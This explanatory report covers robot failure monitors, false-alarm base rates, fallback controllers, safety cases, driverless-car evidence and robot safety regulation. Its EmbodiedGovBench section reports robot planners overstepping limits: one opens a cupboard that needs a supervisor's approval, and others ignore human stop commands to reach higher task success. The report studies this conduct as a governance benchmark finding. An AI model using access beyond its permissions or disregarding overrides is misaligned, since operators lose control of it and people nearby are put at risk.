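Park and colleagues trained a monitor using only whole-run labels, without hand-marked failure times. They trained it to give a failed run a higher maximum score than a successful one, and to give higher scores within a failed run after the sharpest rise than before it. Its alarms still came close to the hand-marked start of failure.

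Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each monitor had caught by different points in a run, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%:

| Monitor | After 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

The simpler SAFE caught the most failures by the end of a run but the fewest by the halfway point. An engineer who only wants to sort finished parts might choose it, while one who wants to prevent breakages would probably prefer the version with memory. All three caught less than 40% of failures in the first half of a run.

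### How many alarms are right

Suppose a monitor catches 75% of failures and has a 10% false-alarm rate. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, slightly above the 80% that ReAP averaged over four simulated settings. The table shows its results on 1,000 runs of two robots, one with an 80% success rate and one with a 98% success rate.

| | 80% success | 98% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 200 | 20 |
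| Failures caught | 150 | 15 |
| Failures missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Total alarms | 230 | 113 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 65% | 13% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but the better robot has fewer failures to detect and more successful runs that can set off a false alarm, so most of the alarms for that robot are wrong. This is called the base-rate problem, and it gets worse as robots improve. It doesn't show up in the usual test sets because about half of their runs are failures. In such a set, 88% of this monitor's alarms would be right.

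If each task takes 30 seconds, the 98% robot fails about once every 25 minutes. Its monitor raises an alarm about every four and a half minutes. If a person has to respond to every alarm, the robot's mean time between interventions is much shorter than if people responded only to failures. The operator may also start to ignore the alarms, since about seven out of eight are false.

When the robot succeeds in 98% of runs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.5%, with no drop in the detection rate, for half of the alarms to be right. Calibrating for that rate takes at least 65 successful runs.

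Another option is to check each alarm with a slower, more accurate monitor, such as a large vision-language model. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of real failures and dismisses 90% of false alarms. About 23 of the 113 alarms would remain, and 58% of those would be real failures. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same camera.

### What happens after an alarm

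The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. An arm bolted to a table with brakes on its joints can usually stop at any moment without making things worse, so a false alarm delays the work by only a few seconds.

The robot can also retry, but if it always fails at the same cup position, this only delays the call for help.

A third response is to ask a person for help, who may restart the task, steer the arm through the difficult part or clear the table. The person needs time to understand what has happened, so the robot must be able to wait safely.

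The fourth is to hand over to a fallback controller, a simpler program that engineers have checked thoroughly. A well-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s. It has three parts: an advanced controller that normally runs the system, a simple controller that can keep it safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch while the simple controller can still recover the system, which may mean switching before the advanced controller has clearly failed.

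For a robot arm, the advanced controller could be a VLA. The fallback might slow the arm, put down whatever it is holding and move back along a known path. The fallback can be simple enough to check because it doesn't have to finish the task.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. It lets them base the safety case on the decision module and the fallback, without proving that the learned policy is safe. But this works only if the decision module is dependable. Limits on speed, force and joint angles are fairly dependable because the robot can measure these quantities directly. A learned monitor that misses a quarter of failures can still reduce the number of failed tasks, but it is not dependable enough to protect against injury, so that protection needs to come from the simpler limits.

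The fallback may also depend on the same parts as the policy. If it uses the same camera image as the VLA to find a clear place to set down a glass, a cloth over the camera can make the fallback fail at the same time as the VLA and a monitor that reads the VLA's activations.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts power to its motors mid-step, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Locking the joints doesn't help, because a rigid robot topples if its weight is no longer over its feet. Safety standards for balancing robots have to address this problem.

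A fall also leaves little time to react. Once a robot with its centre of mass one metre above the ground has started to topple, its lean roughly doubles every 0.2 seconds, which is about as long as STAC takes to run one check. A balancing robot therefore needs a fast balance controller that keeps running after an alarm, brings the feet to a stable position and lowers the body before the motors switch off.

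Stopping can also be unsafe when a robot is holding something, even if the robot can't fall over. Some grippers open when they lose power, so cutting the power drops the load. Freezing with the gripper closed is safer if the robot is holding a box, but a kettle that is already pouring will keep pouring. If two arms are lifting a tray and only one stops, the tray tips. The safe response depends on what the robot is doing, so engineers have to plan and test a response for each stage of the task.

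### Detection, delay and recovery together

A monitor prevents a failure only if it detects the problem, the alarm comes in time and the response works. Let *f* be the robot's failure rate without a monitor, *d* the share of failures the monitor detects, *e* the share of those alarms that come early enough, and *r* the share of timely responses that save the task. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate, and *h* the chance that responding to a false alarm ruins a run that would have succeeded. The failure rate with the monitor is then

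f(1 − d × e × r) + (1 − f) × a × h.

Suppose the robot with 98% success uses the monitor that catches 75% of failures with 10% false alarms. If 80% of the correct alarms come in time and 90% of timely responses work, the monitor prevents 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 54% of failures, which lowers the failure rate from 2% to 0.92%. If 1% of false alarms cause a run to fail that would have succeeded, they add about 0.1 percentage points, for a total of about 1.02%.

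If 10% of false alarms ruin a good run, they add 0.98 percentage points to the failure rate, bringing it to 1.9%, so the monitor provides almost no benefit. If more than about 11% do, the monitor makes the robot less reliable. Handling false alarms carefully can therefore matter more than improving the detector, especially for a robot that rarely fails.

Making alarms earlier can also prevent more failures than adding alarms. Raising the detection rate from 75% to 90% would increase the share of prevented failures from 54% to 65%. Keeping the detection rate at 75% but making every alarm timely would increase that share to 68%.

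The delay includes the wait for the monitor's next check as well as its computing time. An arm moving at half a metre per second reaches a glass 20 centimetres away in 0.4 seconds, and it needs part of that time to brake. In Cowling's tests, ACT planned 3.3 seconds of movement at once, so a monitor that ran only when a new plan arrived could be more than three seconds late. Liu and colleagues run ReAP's image check continuously, at about 10 milliseconds per check, and run its prediction once per plan, before the arm moves.

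The values of *e*, *r* and *h* in this example are assumptions, because these studies focus on detection. In tests on a real robot, Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms but let the robot continue, so they could compare all the monitors on the same runs. Ma and colleagues leave intervention and recovery to future work.

A tester could measure the combined effect by running the robot from the same starting states with the monitor's responses switched on and then off. If the robot succeeds 98% of the time, detecting an improvement to 99% would take about 2,300 runs in each condition, which is as long a test as comparing Xiaomi's robot with human workers.

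## What benchmark results can and cannot assure

Suppose a hospital kitchen wants a robot arm to load its dishwashers. The maker reports 588 successes in 600 rollouts, a success rate of 98% with a 95% interval from about 96.5% to 98.9%. To conclude from this result that the robot is fit for the kitchen, the manager has to assume that the test conditions resembled those in the kitchen, that the rollouts were independent, that the score captures the harms that matter, and that the delivered robot is the same as the one tested.

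### From a test score to one kitchen

A success rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 30 of the 600 rollouts took place in dim light, and the robot succeeded in 21 of them, compared with 567 of the 570 in good light. If half of the kitchen's work happens on a dim night shift, the robot's expected success rate across all shifts is about 85%. The manager can do this calculation only if the maker publishes results for each condition, and only for conditions that the test included.

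The benchmark itself may also be flawed. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers build robot benchmarks and argues that a benchmark's quality often limits what its results can show. It suggests checking whether the tasks cover the intended abilities or only the cases that were easy to generate, whether different people would interpret the instructions and pass criteria the same way, and whether test material could have leaked into training data.

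If rollouts depend on each other, the interval around the 98% is too narrow. Dependence also matters after the sale, because every robot in a fleet may run the same network. Suppose the kitchen has 20 robots, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unusable on a given day. If they fail independently, all 20 will practically never fail on the same day, but if they all fail for the same reason, such as a new supplier's transparent cups, the whole fleet will be unusable on about one day every three years.

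The score may also leave out harm. Dropping a plastic beaker and cutting someone's hand each count as one failure, and a robot that bumps into a cook before racking the plate may be scored a success. If the robot injured nobody in 600 rollouts, the chance of an injury is probably below 0.5% per task, by the rule of three. Those rollouts measure the success rate quite precisely, but they are almost no evidence that the robot is safe, because a 0.5% limit still allows five injuries a day at 1,000 tasks a day.

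### When the robot changes after the test

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. They want any change to the model, a prompt, a tool or the workflow to be documented and the affected parts to be tested again.

An updated network can have the same success rate as the old one but fail in different scenes. Even showing that it is not much worse on average takes a long test. Suppose the old version succeeds 98% of the time and the maker wants to show that the new one is at most one percentage point worse. A test with a 5% chance of passing a version that is one point worse and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good needs about 2,400 rollouts of each version. At 50 seconds per rollout, including the reset, that is about 33 hours of robot time per version, for updates that may come every month.

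Other changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New network | Success rates, failure searches, monitor thresholds | Stopping distance, limits on contact force |
| New gripper | Success rates, contact pressure, reach, stopping distance | Tests of the emergency-stop circuit |
| Moved camera | Success rates, monitor thresholds, simulator validation | Stopping distance, limits on contact force |

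A new gripper affects the physical safeguards as well as the policy. A heavier one makes the arm take longer to stop, and a longer one may let the arm reach past the fenced area. Moving a camera doesn't affect those safeguards but can ruin the policy's performance, as LIBERO-Plus showed.

### How many miles a safe car needs

Self-driving cars are the best-studied example of how much testing a safety claim needs. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of US traffic in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, they would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

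Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%. The estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would occur over about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet with a fatality rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers.

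Less serious outcomes are more common and therefore need fewer miles:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

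Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish safety before a company releases its cars. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because the events testers need to count become rarer.

The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a regulator who requires this evidence before allowing such a fleet on the road can't use the fleet to collect it.

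### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. That calculation requires a record with no deaths. According to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

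At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three fatal outcomes over 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, even with so few crashes. Waymo needed far fewer miles to show this than in Kalra and Paddock's 20% example because the difference is so large.

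Independent researchers have confirmed the direction of this result in a smaller sample. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. According to Clubic, the sample covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, the reduction was larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses count different kinds of crash, over different periods and against different benchmarks. A city's estimate of how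 much safer driverless taxis would make its streets could differ considerably depending on which outcome it chose.

The record also covers only some conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports the company's warnings that the cities it serves have almost no snow and that the comparison can't fully account for factors such as the time of day. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so the crash count there would not have prompted the pause.

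Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that dashboards of total figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and minor incidents. An average over 271 million miles can hide a dangerous situation that occurs once in a million, even if the injury figures are correct.

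The miles also come from many versions of the software, but a fleet this large can collect new evidence fairly quickly. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June. At the human rate, there would be 10 or 11 crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so a new version that had none would already look much safer than human drivers.

### What carries over to factories and homes

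Suppose a buyer accepts at most one serious injury per million hours of robot work. Showing that a robot meets this limit takes about three million hours of work without a serious injury. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would need about five years to reach that total, and 10,000 robots would need 19 days.

Learned manipulation robots have no public incident record comparable to the one for driverless cars. US companies must report driverless-car crashes to a federal agency, and police records provide a human crash rate for the same cities. Even so, the IIHS's president says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Manipulation robots also lack a human baseline, since nobody knows, for example, how many injuries people cause per million dishwasher loads. Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports can't give a failure rate without a measure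 of exposure, such as hours worked. They propose public registries that would record how many systems are in use and how much they work.

Kitchens vary more than roads do, so a thousand hours of operation in one kitchen is good evidence of how a robot will perform there, but weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

A bolted-down robot arm in a kitchen or factory can usually switch off safely, unlike a car at speed, so engineers can often separate the arm's ability to do its job from its ability to avoid hurting people.

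### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and uses crash statistics afterwards as a check.

Part of the safety case for the kitchen robot might look like this:

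| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it can hit a person | Measured stopping distance and a certified scanner | A heavier gripper |
| It rarely breaks glass in this kitchen | Real rollouts, weighted by how often each condition occurs there | New lamps, new glasses or a new network |
| Unusual scenes don't cause dangerous movements | Failure searches in simulation, with the worst cases repeated on the real arm | A simulator that doesn't match the arm |
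| The robot stops when conditions leave its intended range | The monitor's detection rate and tests of the fallback | An update after the monitor's calibration |

A benchmark score can support the claim about glass if the benchmark resembles the kitchen. It is not evidence for the claim about stopping, because stopping depends on brakes and a scanner. Simulation can widen the search for dangerous scenes, but only as far as someone has checked the simulator against the real arm. The last claim needs evidence about the monitor and the response together.

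UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that bases its whole assessment on such a case. The US standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the developer's argument must cover, such as sensor faults, unusual road users, maintenance and software updates, and an independent assessor checks the argument. It does not set a required number of test miles or a pass mark.

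The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the safety case's claims during use. Suppose the kitchen's safety case assumes that people reach into the arm's workspace at most once a day, but the scanner records ten reaches a day. The developer then has to revise the argument, even if the robot has injured nobody. Unlike crash or injury counts, these indicators give the developer a reason to act before a serious accident.

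UL 4600 doesn't apply directly to robots in a kitchen, because many of its topics concern driving. Its method transfers more easily. Pan and colleagues propose a similar method for AI systems in general, a "reliability case" that lists the changes after which its evidence is no longer valid.

A safety case can still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the fire hazard. A developer who writes a safety case for its own robot may make the same mistake, so the assessor should look for evidence against the claims as well as for them.

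### What current rules ask for

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the fences and the task. The revision incorporates requirements for robots that share a space with people, which ISO had published separately, and adds detail on safety functions and cybersecurity. The standard sets no minimum success rate for a learned policy, so an installation could comply even if the robot dropped half of the plates it handled, provided this didn't injure anyone. The standard excludes consumer products, so a home robot needs other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

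Part 2 matters most when a robot moves from testing to a site, because it requires a risk assessment of the actual installation. An arm that is acceptable with a foam gripper may be unacceptable with a knife.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including those with legs. The project began in 2025 and was still a draft in 2026, so a maker of factory humanoids can't yet rely on it as a finished standard.

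ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may check their own compliance for most machines, but an independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A neural network that stops a robot arm when a camera shows someone approaching could fall under this rule.

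Whether the rule applies depends on what the learned part does. If a VLA only loads dishes and a conventional scanner handles the safety stops, the VLA isn't performing a safety function, so its use of machine learning alone doesn't trigger the independent assessment. The manufacturer still has to consider its behaviour in the general risk assessment. For self-evolving control systems, the regulation also requires that learning can't make the machine exceed the limits set in that assessment.

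Updates can shift legal responsibility. If someone modifies a machine after its sale in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a risk that calls for new protective measures, the regulation treats that person as the manufacturer. This applies to digital changes as well as physical ones. A kitchen that installs its own network on a robot could therefore have to assess the robot again.

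The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added separate duties for AI that acts as a safety component in machinery requiring independent assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Advice on how the two laws fit together may be out of date if it was written before the amendment.

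### The case for testing the whole deployment

The hospital could not use any of these rules to determine whether the robot will still be useful after six months. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando argues that this requires deployment evidence, such as how long the robot takes to install, how often someone has to rescue it, and whether an update breaks anything. He distinguishes this from capability evidence, such as success rates.

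Ando also widens the idea of an operating range to a "site envelope", which includes working routines, network connections and the limits of the model's understanding as well as space and lighting. For example, a hospital delivery robot may be inside its mapped area but outside its site envelope because the lifts are overloaded. He wants tests to measure how quickly a robot detects that it has left the envelope and how safely it then reduces its activity.

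Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their average score. Ando's proposal goes further and treats safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the site envelope as gates. Good results elsewhere can't make up for a score below the minimum on any of them.

Ando's most practical suggestion is that each robotics paper include a one-page "evidence card" that reports measures such as setup time, interventions and energy use, and marks any missing ones "not measured". This would take researchers little effort and would stop readers from mistaking a missing measurement for a good result. The larger framework is less developed. Ando, who works at Panasonic, presents no new data and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such scores predict later failures. He also does not specify the minimum scores for each industry.

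*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) turned part of this broader approach into a test. It measures whether a robot uses only the functions it has permission to use, copes with updates, obeys human overrides and keeps adequate records. In one example, a robot can't find a mug and opens a cupboard that requires a supervisor's approval. It finds the mug and completes the task, so an ordinary benchmark would record a success.

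One study ran four simulated planners through 125 household scenarios. One planner pursued only task success. Another added a filter that checked permissions, software versions and human requests. The other two imitated SayCan and Code-as-Policies, published designs that have no such filter.

| Planner | Task success | Governance score | Overrides detected | Task success in override tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
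| Task success only | 89.6% | 0.58 | 0% | 100% |
| SayCan-style | 89.6% | 0.72 | 0% | 100% |
| Code-as-Policies-style | 88.0% | 0.64 | 56% | 92% |
| With governance filter | 69.6% | 0.94 | 100% | 52% |

The last two columns show the most useful result. In the override tests, a person told the robot to stop or change what it was doing. The two planners that ignored every request completed every task, while the planner that noticed every request completed about half. A robot can therefore get a higher success rate by disobeying a stop command.

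The governance scores are weaker evidence. Qin and colleagues built the filter to check many of the things that the benchmark grades, so its high score is unsurprising. The imitated designs are simplified versions of the original systems. The paper reports in one place that the Code-as-Policies planner detected 40% of changes in running conditions and in another that it detected 88%. The overall score is an equal average of four parts, so the SayCan-style planner gets 0.72 despite ignoring every human override, though it would probably fail with Ando's gates.

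### Limiting harm without trusting the policy

Many safety engineers would reply that the kitchen doesn't need most of this evidence to protect its staff. A fence keeps people away from the arm, a speed limit reduces the force of a collision, and a certified stop halts the arm when someone comes too close. These safeguards work the same way however often the policy succeeds.

The required distance can be calculated without knowing anything about the policy. Safety standards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to stop the arm. In that half second, the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and about 0.2 metres while slowing down. The scanner therefore has to trigger the stop when the person is at least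 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error.

Safeguards can also reach failure rates too low for any test of a policy to demonstrate. Engineers often build a robot's safety functions to a grade called Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, one complete robot would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple components, taking into account duplicate circuits and regular self-checks. They can't do the same for a network with billions of weights. A software update to the policy doesn't change these circuits, so the evidence for them remains valid.

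This reply is largely right for a robot arm behind a fence. The policy's failures there waste time and break plates, and the owner can decide how many failures are acceptable.

Limiting a robot's force is a weaker safeguard when the danger comes from what the robot is holding. A force of 50 newtons spread over a square centimetre of padding is unlikely to injure a hand. The same force on the square millimetre at the tip of a knife produces 100 times the pressure and can pierce the skin. An arm carrying hot soup can scald someone without touching them. The installer can ban knives and soup, but the robot then has to recognise them, so safety depends partly on the learned policy.

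Some harms also occur after the robot has finished. A badly fitted part may fail in a car a year later, and a dirty plate may make a patient ill. Inspection can catch some of these mistakes, but a stop button can't prevent them, because the arm moves normally while making them.

Homes usually have no room for a fence, and the robot has to work close to children, pets and untrained people. Slowing the arm from 1 to 0.25 metres per second reduces the energy of a collision to a sixteenth, but the robot may then be too slow to be worth buying. If a scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes within a metre, the robot can't help a person get dressed. A legged robot also needs working motors and a working balance controller to stop safely.

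A slow, gentle robot can also do serious harm by choosing the wrong action, even if it carries that action out correctly. It might give someone another patient's tablets or leave a gas hob on. Separate checks, such as a barcode reader on the medicine box or an automatic gas valve, can prevent some of these mistakes. Where no such check exists, people's safety depends on the policy itself.
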